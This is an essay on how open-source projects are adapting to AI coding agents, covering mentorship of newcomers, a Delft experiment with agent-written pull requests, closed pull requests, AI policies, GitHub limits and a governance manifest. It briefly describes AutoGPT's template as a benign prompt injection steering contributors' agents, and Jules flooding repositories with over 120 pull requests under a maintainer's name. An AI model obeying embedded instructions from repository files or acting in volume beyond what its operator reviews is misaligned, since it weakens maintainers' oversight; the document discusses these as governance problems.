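Daniel Stenberg knows most of curl's code because he has worked on it for decades. If he stopped, somebody else would need to know it well enough to take over. Open-source projects have often found such people among contributors who started with small changes, so some maintainers leave small changes to people even when an agent could make them just as well. Others limit agents because they enjoy writing the code or value the relationships they form while reviewing it, and these reasons would still apply if agents never made mistakes.

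### How a small task trains a maintainer

A newcomer who takes a task labelled "good first issue" has to find the right part of the code, change it and answer a reviewer. In *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, Gregorio Robles and Daniel German argue that this process produces maintainers as well as code. The newcomer learns how the project is built and its conventions, while the maintainers learn whether the newcomer has good technical judgement and replies to questions. After enough of these exchanges, the maintainers may offer the newcomer more authority. In CPython, for example, a contributor can become a triager and later a core developer.

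Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, describes going through this himself before he founded the drawing tool tldraw. He wanted more arrowheads in Excalidraw, another drawing tool, so he wrote the code and opened a pull request. The maintainers closed it the next day and pointed him to their rule that changes start with an issue. He read up on the history and discovered that the hard part was the design. For example, users needed a way to choose a different arrowhead for each end of an arrow. After several rounds of prototypes and discussion, he opened a new pull request, which the maintainers merged.

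Some projects hand over authority much sooner. The maintainer of the icon collection Super Tiny Icons writes on shkspr.mobi that people who send decent pull requests get permission to change the code directly and approve other people's work. The maintainer calls this "totally mad and irresponsible" but says it has worked well.

If an agent takes an easy issue, the project gets the fix but nobody learns from making it. In February 2026, an agent tried to take an issue that matplotlib had kept for people.

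Whether it makes sense to keep such tasks for people depends on how many newcomers stay. Suppose a maintainer could fix an easy issue in two hours, or spend three hours guiding a newcomer through it. If one newcomer in 50 stays and eventually gives the project 100 hours of work, the average is two hours per newcomer. Guiding a newcomer then takes three hours and gains four, including the two hours the maintainer would have spent on the fix. If an agent can fix the issue with ten minutes of the maintainer's time, the gain falls to two hours and ten minutes, which is less than the time spent guiding. But if one newcomer in 20 stays, the average contribution is five hours, and guiding newcomers is worthwhile even with an agent available. These figures are invented, but they show how a sensible maintainer could stop mentoring without thinking any less of newcomers.

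### Signs that the path is narrowing

This path was unreliable before coding agents existed. *How to discourage open source contributions*, an older essay, describes people who send a few patches to a couple of projects, hear nothing and don't know where to go next.

Most projects also have few tasks labelled for beginners. In the master's thesis *Investigating Agentic AI Contributions on "Good First Issues" in Open-Source Projects* (Delft University of Technology, 2026), Sabău counted 73,149 Python repositories with at least 100 stars and 10 forks. Only 2,185 of them, about 3%, had two or more good first issues from the previous six months. Some of the others were inactive, and a project can welcome newcomers without using the label. Earlier research that Sabău cites found that nearly half of labelled issues are not resolved by newcomers.

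Some projects have since restricted newcomers further. Joplin, a note-taking app, will accept pull requests only from long-term contributors and close the rest without review, according to Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*. Its maintainers blame a lack of time for review and maintenance. Documenso, which makes document-signing software, now merges outside work only from a few people its team has invited. Documenso's *Why We're Pausing External Pull Requests* (2026) cites attacks on the software supply chain as the reason. Ladybird, a web browser with more than 1,200 contributors, stopped accepting public pull requests in June 2026, according to Shigeoka's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (2026).

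Newcomers may face more suspicion even where they can still contribute. Rémi Verschelde, who helps maintain the game engine Godot, says the maintainers have to "second guess every PR from new contributors" several times a day, according to PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*. The project prides itself on welcoming beginners, but maintainers cannot easily tell whether faulty code came from a careless AI user or a beginner who made an honest mistake.

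Attackers can earn maintainers' trust too. In 2024, someone who had done this at xz, a compression tool, abused that trust to plant a backdoor. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) notes that the malicious releases came from an already trusted account, and argues that closing pull requests reduces poor submissions but does little about this kind of attack. Closing them could still make the attack slower or harder to begin, since a stranger would have fewer ways to build a reputation.

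These examples show that some projects have changed how they treat newcomers, but not that fewer newcomers are becoming maintainers. Robles and German expect the effects to take years to appear, because a project can keep working well until one of its few maintainers leaves.

### Ninety pull requests from Delft

Sabău's main experiment tested how maintainers respond when an agent does work meant for newcomers. Between 18 January and 4 March 2026, Sabău sent 90 pull requests to 45 active projects written in Python, TypeScript or Java, two to each project. Each addressed an open "good first issue" with no pull request attached. Sabău left out documentation and translation, which AI tools already handled well.

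GitHub Copilot, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, planned and wrote each change, ran the relevant tests and drafted the pull request description. Sabău checked the result, submitted it from a personal GitHub account and passed the maintainers' comments to the agent. A third of the pull requests went to projects with instruction files for AI tools, and all of these pull requests disclosed the use of AI. The rest went to projects without such files, and half of those pull requests disclosed it.

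Maintainers merged exactly half of the 90.

| Instruction files for AI tools | AI use disclosed | Merged | No activity for 30 days | Closed by a maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| No | Yes | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| No | No | 17 | 7 | 6 |

(The thesis lists eight inactive pull requests in the last group, but the merged and closed ones leave room for only seven.)

Disclosure made almost no difference to how many pull requests were merged, although groups of 30 are too small to rule out a gap of 20 percentage points. The lower rate at projects with instruction files is more surprising, because their maintainers seem to be comfortable with AI, but it may be due to chance. The difference from the other disclosed group is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.038), but Sabău made three such comparisons without adjusting for multiple comparisons. The two pull requests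 sent to one project also had the same maintainers, so they were not really independent.

When maintainers commented, they mostly wrote about the code. Sabău and a second reader sorted the comments by theme and counted 112 remarks about code quality, 96 about whether the change worked and 23 that expressed distrust of AI. Distrust was more common when maintainers rejected a change. They cited AI in nine of the 16 pull requests they closed, usually because they saw too little evidence that a person had checked the work or because the project had a policy against AI. Two of the nine violated a ban on AI assistance with good first issues, which the project introduced after Sabău had submitted them.

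One maintainer closed two related pull requests mainly because the author responded to questions about design decisions with new commits and never with a written answer. Sabău's procedure had no step for replying to questions. A human newcomer who knew less than the agent could have kept the conversation going by admitting they didn't know.

Sabău suggests that maintainers may be less patient with agents' work than with human newcomers, since so many pull requests went unanswered. The experiment could not test this because it included no pull requests written by people. Maintainers who were not told that AI was involved merged about as many pull requests as those in the comparable group who were told. Thirty days is also a short wait for projects such as CPython.

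The results come from one account with a sparse profile, mostly one model, and projects that Sabău chose because they were active and had a contributor guide. Smaller or less organised projects might respond differently. Each merged pull request also took an issue that a beginner might have wanted. Sabău did not measure how this affected beginners, and the thesis's discussion of ethics covers maintainers' time, disclosure and faulty code but not this effect.

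### Stewardship communities

Robles and German think that closing pull requests can change the kind of community a project has. They call a project a "stewardship community" when a small core keeps control of the coding while everyone else contributes reports, ideas and discussion. They took the name from land trusts, which look after land for people who use it but do not control it.

They first argue that a maintainer who understands a problem may now spend less time directing an agent to write the solution than checking a stranger's. The stranger's code therefore loses its value to the project, even if it is good and written by hand. The maintainer still needs outsiders' knowledge of the problem, such as how a bug appears on their computers or why a missing feature matters to them.

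Robles and German studied the AI policies of 209 projects and found several that limit who can contribute code. At Swamp, outsiders report problems, and the project's engineers and agents write the code. OpenAI's Codex accepts code only by invitation. Shigeoka reports that some developers have adapted by sending Codex a written proposal with a link to a working version in their own copy of the repository.

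The authors predict three long-term problems:

- **Who contributes.** People tend to form ties with others like themselves, so a project that admits coders by invitation may end up with a narrower group. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires a maintainer to vouch for first-time contributors, which could have this effect.
- **What gets built.** A user with an unusual need could once write the feature and offer it to the project. Under the new arrangement, the feature exists only if the core decides to spend time on it.
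- **Who takes over.** A few people with good agents can keep a project busy and healthy for years while all the knowledge of it stays with them.

The last prediction is the most serious because the problem would stay hidden until a key maintainer left. Until then, issues would get answers and releases would arrive on time. Robles and German want projects to train successors deliberately, as land trusts do. They do not want projects to reopen pull requests to everybody, since that would bring back the work of reviewing them.

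According to Shigeoka, Ladybird's defenders point to the well-known counterexample of SQLite, a database program that accepts bug reports but strictly controls who may contribute code. SQLite shows that a project can do well for a long time under this arrangement. But SQLite never relied on recruiting volunteers from the people who send patches. It is weaker evidence for projects that have always recruited this way, since they would have to find another method.

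### Why tldraw closed its pull requests

Steve Ruiz announced in January 2026 that tldraw would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. He did this after a stream of poor AI-written changes, some based on faulty issues that his own AI tool had written. Ruiz does not object to AI-written code and expects his team to use AI. But he more generally questioned the need for outsiders to write code, asking "why would I want someone else to write it?"

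The pull requests Ruiz describes often looked good and passed the tests, but many of the contributors had ignored the project's template or never signed its contributor agreement. He sometimes started to repair one with his own AI tool, telling it which existing components to use, and thought it would have been easier to write the change that way from the start. He concluded that outside code was probably worth less than nothing to tldraw, and that the community should contribute "reporting, discussion, perspective, and care".

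Ruiz said the closure would last at least until GitHub gave projects better control over who can contribute. GitHub added new controls the following month, but tldraw stayed closed. The technology newsletter Latent Space reports that he defended the policy again five months after the announcement, citing changes in how people write code and concerns about security. According to its *Contributing* page, tldraw still invites bug reports and feature requests, and people can link to example code in their own copies of the repository.

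In *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, Julien Danjou accepts much of Ruiz's diagnosis. He says a pull request used to be a gift and is now an invoice. But he argues that turning pull requests off "also stops everyone else", including people who would have done careful work. He would prefer pull requests to include evidence that the contributor understands the code and will stay for the review.

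Ruiz's experience can support either side. He believes that at Excalidraw the discussion mattered and the final code was almost a formality, so a newcomer today could have the same discussion without sending code. But he joined that discussion by sending code, and he kept going because he wanted to see his arrowheads in the program. A person who can only make suggestions may have less reason to spend weeks studying the history of a problem.

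tldraw is also in a better position than most to do without contributors. Ruiz runs a company with a paid team, and its licence requires a key for commercial-style production use, so tldraw is not open source in the strict sense. If a developer leaves, the company can hire another. A volunteer project that copied the policy would save the same review time but might lose its only source of new maintainers.

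### Huntley's remix proposal

On 14 October 2026 Geoffrey Huntley, an Australian software engineer, proposed abandoning pull requests. He said he would turn them off for code he publishes in future, and instead provide and maintain instructions for changing it. Users would "remix" the software by altering their own copies, and he would have no duty to adopt or maintain their changes. Isshiki (一色, 2026), editor of the Japanese technology site Deep Insider, describes the principle as "ideas over patches".

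Huntley thinks the pull request was already a problem before AI, because it created an expectation that anyone who publishes code must maintain it without pay. He gives the example of a user who wants to stop Git, the program that records changes to code, from overwriting a project's history. The user writes a small modification to Git and defines it in one place, and it then applies to their development tools, test systems and everything else they run. They do not have to persuade Git's developers to accept it. Huntley says that only a lack of knowledge made this difficult, and that agents have removed that obstacle.

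The proposal addresses a real burden on maintainers. The essay *respectful open source* (2026), whose author kept a fix in their own fork to avoid bothering a maintainer, explains that someone has to make a decision about even a perfect pull request marked "no rush". Whoever merges it may get a bug report about it a year later, long after the contributor has moved on. But the essay also says that forks are so hard to search that nobody else with the bug will find the fix, which is a major weakness of remixing.

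Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that he used to browse other people's forks to see what problems they were having. The AI-written patches he found were often wrong, but he learned from them what to fix, and then fixed it properly for all his users. This is close to what Huntley has in mind, except that it worked because a maintainer volunteered to search the forks.

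Isshiki's main objection is that private versions of software need upkeep. Someone who modifies a browser extension for themselves stops receiving official updates. Browser rules change often, and each person with a private version has to adapt it to every change, which the original author could have handled once for everybody. Huntley built his example with Nix, which is notoriously hard to learn and whose language he has called terrible. His claim that agents have removed the obstacle may therefore hold mainly for people who already use agents well.

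Remixing also changes the problem of succession without solving it. If Huntley lost interest in a program, anybody could carry on with their own copy, but no group would have learned to maintain the shared one. That hardly matters for a small personal tool, but it would be a serious problem for software like curl, whose users need one version that receives every security fix. So far the proposal is one developer's statement of intent, and Isshiki could not confirm that Huntley had turned off pull requests in all his repositories.

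### Review as a relationship

The creator of Cobra, a library used in many command-line programs, describes review in *The Maintainer's Dilemma* as an unspoken contract. The contributor spends hours on a change, the reviewer spends hours considering it, and both learn something. They also form a relationship, which the author thinks is much of what makes open source a community "instead of just a supply chain". If an agent writes or reviews the change, one side of that exchange is missing, however good the result is.

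The author then admits to breaking the contract even when AI wasn't involved. Cobra had 118 open pull requests and Afero, another of the author's projects, had 55. Some had waited for years, partly because the author felt that each deserved a careful reading but never had the time. The author suggests that contributors may feel more respected if an AI replies within a day than if no person ever does. This is a strong argument against maintainers who defend personal review but rarely provide it. Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go language, could simply recommend saying no to AI-written contributions because Go has reviewers paid by Google, who can respond to contributors without the help of agents.

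Agents also raise a problem of ownership. The same maintainer let Jules, a coding agent, work on two small projects and went on a cruise. Jules submitted more than 120 pull requests under the maintainer's name, which contained about five different changes in total. If they had been merged, the projects' history would have credited the maintainer with code they never wrote. That credit may mean little to a volunteer who works partly for the satisfaction of making something.

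*The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) distinguishes between people who publish code to build a company, to look like contributors, or "just for the love of the game". A better agent helps a company ship its product, but it gives people who enjoy solving the problem less reason to take part. The Microsoft survey found that paid developers were similarly attached to coding and mentoring.

People enjoy different kinds of work, though. Ruiz is happy to have an agent write his code, and Astro's maintainers gave their agents the triage work they disliked. So while a maintainer can reasonably keep a task because they enjoy it, that enjoyment is a poor reason for a project to ban agents for everyone.

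### People whom AI helps to take part

AI has also made contributing easier. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests SwiftTerm now receives involve AI. The early ones patched over symptoms, but over the past year most have come close to a correct fix. Maintainers used to half-jokingly tell users who wanted a change to send a patch, because most users could not write one. De Icaza says many now can. People who paste his review comments into a chatbot and return whatever it produces still infuriate him.

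Language is another barrier that AI can lower. When Godot's maintainers ask contributors whether they used AI, some reply that they used it only for the description because their English is poor. De Icaza, whose first language is Spanish, had an AI tool correct his article. A rule against all AI-written text would affect non-native English speakers most, even when they wrote and understood all of their code.

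Getting a change merged is only the first step in joining a project, however. According to Sabău's summary of the study by Gao and colleagues, more than 67.5% of AI-assisted pull requests came from people who owned none of the project's existing code. Projects rarely reviewed these pull requests visibly, so many newcomers may be contributing with AI without the feedback that would teach them about the project or show maintainers what they can do.

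Astro's maintainers have the impression that they now talk to users more, though nobody has measured this. It is the best evidence that agents can leave more time for people. Fred Schott, Astro's creator, is less sure where narrowing a project leads. His newer project, Flue, closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. He told Latent Space that if a project keeps narrowing this way, it is unclear what happens when he and a colleague go on holiday.

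Latent Space suggests that people could instead prove themselves by talking in issues and discussions. This might work, since a person who diagnoses bugs well and explains them patiently has shown some of the skills a maintainer needs. It would not show whether they can change the code without breaking it. A project could test the idea by comparing how many people receive triage or merge rights after arriving through discussions with how many did after arriving through pull requests, when it still accepted them.

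## The rules and settings that divide control

Flue closes every outside pull request automatically, but most projects start by writing a rule and asking people to follow it. A written rule can cover things that software can't detect, such as whether contributors understand their own changes. GitHub's settings can only distinguish between accounts, branches and test results, but outside contributors can't ignore them. Projects that want to reserve a decision for people usually need both.

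### How many projects have a policy

In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1,000 of GitHub's most-starred active repositories and found rules on AI contributions in 118. Of those policies, 51% welcomed AI-assisted work, 27% permitted it without encouraging it, and 22% discouraged or banned it. The researchers searched only contribution guidelines and three standard file names, so they missed any rules kept elsewhere, such as in a pull request template. But policies may be rarer in ordinary projects, because these repositories are among the best known on GitHub and attract more outside contributors than most.

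Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, combined those 118 projects with a community-maintained list of 106, for a total of 209 after removing 15 duplicates. Claude Code first classified the projects, and the researchers then checked every case by hand. They counted 42 projects that prohibit AI contributions, a fifth of the total. This share can't be generalized to open source as a whole, because the community list includes many projects known for rejecting AI. The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. Robles and German quote Ghostty and Jellyfin, a media server, to explain why projects ban AI, but both projects accept AI-assisted code under certain conditions.

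Code quality and the work it creates were the main reason for 18 bans, copyright for 16 and ethics for eight. Better models alone would therefore remove the main reason for fewer than half of the bans.

### What the framework asks of maintainers

Robles and German drew on these policies and earlier research to build a framework of 12 principles for acceptable AI use. It treats a maintainer's review as an investment that may bring no benefit. A review can improve the code, protect the project's design or train a future maintainer. Because of AI, a polished pull request is now weaker evidence that reviewing it will bring any of these benefits.

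Five principles concern the project. For example, each project should decide for itself which uses of AI are valid and whether autonomous agents may submit work. Another five concern contributors, who have to understand their changes, supply evidence and not leave the checking to maintainers.

The last two apply to maintainers, who remain accountable for triage, review, rejection and merging, whatever tools they use. They must also evaluate each contribution directly. AI may summarise a change or flag a problem, but maintainers must accept or reject the change based on their own assessment. Robles and German worry that a maintainer with an AI reviewer could otherwise decide on hundreds of contributions without being able to justify any of those decisions.

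Few projects have written such a rule for themselves. Robles and German found that most AI policies focus only on contributors, and they acknowledge that parts of their framework go beyond what the policies contain. Five projects, including Ghostty and the data library Polars, exempt trusted maintainers from all their AI rules. An exemption lets maintainers use AI but doesn't specify how carefully they must read what their own agents produce.

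Taken literally, the principle on rejection would also forbid an agent from closing a feature request by itself, even if it were following a scope statement the maintainers had written for it.

### Five kinds of rule

The policies use five main kinds of rule, often in combination.

| Rule | What it prevents | How a breach could come to light | Cost to honest contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Code of uncertain ownership | A mark left by the tool, an admission, or a maintainer's suspicion | Careful AI users are shut out, and others may face false accusations |
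| Disclosure | Reviewers mistaking a model's work for the contributor's own | A mark left by the tool | A line to write, and perhaps a harsher review |
| A responsible human | Changes that nobody can explain or repair | Poor answers during review | Time to learn the code and answer questions personally |
| Limits on scope | Large or unwanted changes | A missing link to an approved issue | Waiting for permission to make a small fix |
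| Human review | Code that nobody has read | Before submission, hardly at all; before a merge, a missing approval | Time spent reading, and a longer queue |

PostgREST, which turns a database into a web service, has one of the broadest bans on AI-assisted contributions. Its maintainers forbid "any content that has been created with the assistance of" AI tools. Taken literally, that includes a fix someone typed by hand after a chatbot explained the bug. The interim policy of OpenJDK, the main open-source version of Java, is more lenient. Contributors may use AI privately to understand, debug and review code, as long as they submit no AI output.

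QEMU's maintainers decline contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". They rarely have proof, so the ban depends largely on contributors' honesty. Someone can delete the tool's marks and submit the code anyway. A ban still helps a project worried about copyright, because its maintainers can show that they never knowingly accepted such code. NetBSD, an operating system, has a similar rule, but its core team can approve exceptions in writing.

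Disclosure rules are easier to follow. The Linux kernel and Electron, a toolkit for desktop programs, both use an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message to record an AI tool's help. Hora and Robbes report that 51% of the 118 policies require disclosure, but they count Electron among these, and its policy only encourages it. Some projects want disclosure only when AI did a "significant" or "substantial" part of the work, so two honest people could disagree about whether to disclose the same change. By contrast, the maintainers of the Python library attrs don't want AI tools named as co-authors, because they insist that a person must own the copyright in every line.

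Visible marks of AI use may depend more on contributors' tools and habits than on a project's rules. The maintainers of ClickHouse, a database, tell contributors that they don't have to disclose AI use. But in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) found such marks on 342 of 497 ClickHouse pull requests, often a line crediting Claude. A project that relies on these marks will identify only the contributors who leave them in place.

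Ghostty's policy requires contributors to name the AI tool they used and say how much it did. They must also be able to explain the change, and how it interacts with the rest of the program, without AI's help. People may use AI to draft issues, but they have to review and shorten the text themselves. The maintainers of uv, a tool for installing Python packages, go further and ban autonomous agents. Of the policies in Hora and Robbes's study, 74% require a human in the loop.

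Jellyfin's maintainers prohibit AI-written comments, issues and pull request descriptions because contributors may answer a reviewer's questions with a chatbot's text. NumPy, matplotlib and several other projects accept disclosed AI code but not AI-written bug reports. Robles and German explain that tests can often separate correct code from incorrect, but an invented bug looks real until somebody tries to reproduce it.

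Limits on scope are the easiest to check. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, requires every pull request to link to an issue that is ready for work, and a program can check for that link. The developers of LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, forbid the use of AI on good first issues, a rule that is much harder to check. Only one of the 209 projects, the database DuckDB, explicitly separates bug fixes from new features. It is more open to AI-assisted fixes because people can verify the result of a fix, while a feature needs a judgement about design.

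JabRef, a program for managing references, gives coding agents rules in an instruction file called `AGENTS.md`. The file tells them never to commit generated code without human review and never to automate submissions. Yang and colleagues, who studied 67 projects' AI rules, point out that this works only if the agent reads the file and complies. Once a pull request arrives, maintainers cannot tell from the change whether its author read it carefully. A project can be surer that a change is reviewed between the pull request and the merge, because GitHub can require that review.

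### What GitHub's settings can enforce

The software company Futured publishes a typical set of branch rules. Every change to a protected branch must go through a pull request, pass CI and be reviewed by at least one person. These rules apply whether a person or an agent wrote the code, so they are the main technical limit on a project's own agent once it can write to the repository. They cover only protected branches, and an administrator may be able to bypass them. A project that runs a review agent should also check that the agent's approval can't count as the required human review.

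Strangers sometimes post approvals on pull requests. These don't count towards a merge, but they clutter the discussion, so GitHub (2021) let maintainers restrict who can approve a change or request revisions.

In 2026 GitHub added settings to help projects limit the number of submissions. In February, GitHub (2026) let projects turn off pull requests, which also hides existing ones, or accept them only from collaborators, the people a project has given access. In late June, GitHub (2026) let projects allow only people with write access to open issues. This stops invented bug reports, but it also stops ordinary users from reporting real bugs through issues.

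On 17 June, GitHub (2026) added a milder setting that lets maintainers cap how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit has to close one or get one merged before opening another. Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors. Since August, organisations have been able to set one limit for all their repositories, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

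The cap stops one account from filling the queue, but it doesn't limit the total number of open pull requests. With a cap of two, 50 strangers can still have 100 open between them, and one person can exceed the limit by using several accounts. Drafts don't count towards the cap. The developers of Jaeger, which traces requests through large computer systems, already had their own limit for new contributors, and may put extra pull requests on hold or close them.

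An attacker could get around a limit on open pull requests by using an exempt account. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) told fellow maintainers of GRASS, an open-source mapping system, that he had left the list of exceptions empty, which would give the project some protection if somebody hijacked a close collaborator's account. In *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, GitHub proposes exempting people automatically, based on signals such as an earlier merged pull request or the age of their account. That would save maintainers work, but an attacker could earn the exemption with one harmless fix.

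These settings divide people by their access to the project and don't detect AI, so a careful newcomer who writes everything by hand faces the same cap as somebody running an agent. They also don't restrict the maintainers' own agent if it has write access. Limits on that agent have to come from its own settings, such as the safe outputs in GitHub Agentic Workflows.

Vouching divides people by reputation. Vouch, a system by the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, lets a project require an endorsement before someone can take part in chosen areas, such as pull requests. Projects can also accept each other's endorsements, forming what Yang and colleagues call a web of trust. This makes it easier for a newcomer endorsed by one project to start at another, but it also spreads bad endorsements. Vouching most disadvantages honest people who know nobody in the project. Reviewers also can't tell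 from an endorsement of a person whether that person read a particular change.

### AutoGPT's checks on other people's agents

AutoGPT, an open-source platform for building AI agents, leaves its pull requests open and tries to influence how contributors' agents behave. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes this approach, based on a May interview with AutoGPT maintainer Nicholas Tindle. The project had around 150 open pull requests at the time, many written by agents. Tindle regards these as "somebody else paying for your compute".

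The team first wrote better contributor guidelines, but these had no effect because agents don't look for documentation unless something directs them to it. It then put `AGENTS.md` files beside the code they describe and added skills, which are instruction files with a short description of when to open them. Too many instruction files made matters worse by filling the agents' context with irrelevant material.

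Several checks back up the instructions:

- The instructions warn agents that the project will close any pull request that ignores its template. The team built a tool to do this but never needed to run it, because the agents complied.
- The template asks for a test plan, in words that trigger a testing skill. The agent starts the application and tries out the change.
- CI blocks a merge if the tests cover too little of the code. Agents notice the failure and write more tests.
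- Contributors must sign a licence agreement in a web browser, which agents were bad at. If nobody signs within a week, the project closes the pull request and invites the contributor to sign and reopen it.
- Before marking a reviewer's comment as resolved, an agent has to link to the commit that fixed the problem.

The test plan is in effect a harmless prompt injection that gets the contributor's agent to do the testing, and the contributor pays for it. The coverage rule is weaker, because high coverage doesn't guarantee good tests. The signature shows that a person was probably present, but not that they read the change. Once agents can handle the sign-in, it will no longer show that a person was present either.

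Tindle is more forgiving of people who ignore the template, because he takes this as a sign that they are human. That spares honest contributors some of the work of following rules written for machines. But if agents' operators find out, they also have a reason to ignore the template.

### Evidence that rules change outcomes

According to GitHub, AutoGPT's maintainers now almost never receive pull requests that don't work. Instead, they receive working changes that don't fit the project's plans. This is the most direct claim that such checks improve contributions, but it is one maintainer's account without figures. Coding agents were also improving at the time, which may explain part of the change. It is easier to credit AutoGPT for agents following its template, since better models alone wouldn't lead agents to fill in that particular form.

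The large policy studies can't settle the question. Yang and colleagues analysed what projects had written, but didn't measure whether people complied or whether reviews became easier. They report that Zig's developers expected fewer violations of their AI ban after moving from GitHub to Codeberg, a platform that didn't push users towards AI tools. A count of violations before and after the move would help test that expectation.

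Most of the public evidence on GitHub's new limits is about demand for them. Visual Studio Magazine (2026) inferred that maintainers' response to the pull request controls had encouraged GitHub to extend them to issues. Maintainers may like a setting because it reduces their queue, even if it also turns away people who would have become good contributors. A fair test would track both the queue and the contributors turned away.

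Disclosing AI use barely affected merges in the Delft experiment, which is the closest thing to a controlled test of a rule. This result should somewhat reassure honest contributors who fear that disclosure will count against them.

### A manifest that agents can read

Under written policies, a reviewer has to work out what each change requires. Gao and colleagues propose an Agent Governance Manifest, a file that states the requirements in a form both people and software can read. The prototype has a plain-text version for people and a structured version for programs.

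| Part of the manifest | What the project specifies |
|---|---|
| Risk zones | How risky a change to each part of the repository is |
| Evidence | What a contributor must supply at each level of risk, such as test results and known limitations |
| Contributor confirmation | When a person must declare that they have inspected the change and accept responsibility |
| Review gates | What must be complete before the change can move on to technical review or a merge decision |

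In the prototype, documentation is low risk, tests are medium, and the program's core logic is high. Login code, dependencies and the workflows that run automation are critical. Suppose a contributor's agent edits a CI workflow. It reads the manifest, finds that the file is critical, and drafts a package listing the files it changed, the tests it ran and any missing evidence. It then stops so the contributor can check and confirm the package. The maintainer, perhaps with another agent's help, compares the package with the manifest and decides what to do. Contributors don't have to reveal their prompts, and they can't mark the maintainer's review as complete.

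Gao and colleagues examined 50 repositories to see whether projects already had something similar to their design. Although 58% had instruction files for agents, only 10% had any rule for classifying the risk of a contribution, and 4% specified evidence for AI-assisted or high-risk changes. No project coordinated all four parts of the design. Because the researchers chose those parts themselves, this shows that their design is new, but not whether projects need it.

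In the main test, 15 participants used AI agents to review five sample changes each, some with ordinary materials and some with the manifest's. With the manifest's materials, 37 of 38 reviews gave the correct risk level, compared with 15 of 37 without them. But those materials included a summary of the risk, while the ordinary ones left out the project's risk zones. The test therefore shows that reviewers can use a classification when they have one, but not that they found more bugs or made better decisions about merging.

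Another 15 people prepared 45 contributions with agents. All 45 final packages had the right risk level and review status, and 41 passed a strict format check. The other four failed mostly because they lacked details about test commands and results. Between the draft and the final version, the only fields that changed were those recording the package's stage and the person's confirmation. Most of the drafts may have needed no correction, but people also confirmed the four faulty packages without repairing them.

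Gao and colleagues have not tried the manifest in a working project. They acknowledge that it can't stop people from ignoring the rules or making false declarations. It would also add paperwork, which they want projects to keep light for low-risk changes.

### When one person approves everything

The unrepaired packages point to a weakness in every rule that ends with human approval. GitHub can record that a person approved a change, but not how carefully they reviewed it. Agents worsen this problem because they can increase the number of changes without adding reviewers. In Raida's study, a developer usually handled an agent's pull request alone.

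A maintainer with ten hours a week for reviews can spend half an hour on each of 20 pull requests, but only six minutes on each of 100. In both cases, every merge has an approval and meets the project's branch rules. If a proper review takes half an hour, the maintainer with 100 pull requests no longer controls most of what gets merged, although their permissions haven't changed.

A project can use the time it has for review to work out how many changes its own agent should open. With *H* hours a week for review and *t* hours needed for each change, it can properly review *H* ÷ *t* changes a week. If it has ten hours and each change takes half an hour, it can review 20. If outsiders send 12, the agent should open no more than eight. Maintainers can set that limit for their own agent, but GitHub's cap applies to each outside account, so it can't guarantee that outsiders will send no more than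 12 in total.

An AI reviewer can reduce *t* by finding bugs and running tests, but under Robles and German's principle the maintainer still has to know enough about the change to defend the decision.

For risky changes, a project can require approval from someone other than the person who gave the agent its task, if another reviewer is available. It can also have a second maintainer reread a random sample of approved changes. If the second maintainer keeps finding problems that the first reviewer should have caught, the project needs to slow its agent down, even if every merge followed the rules.
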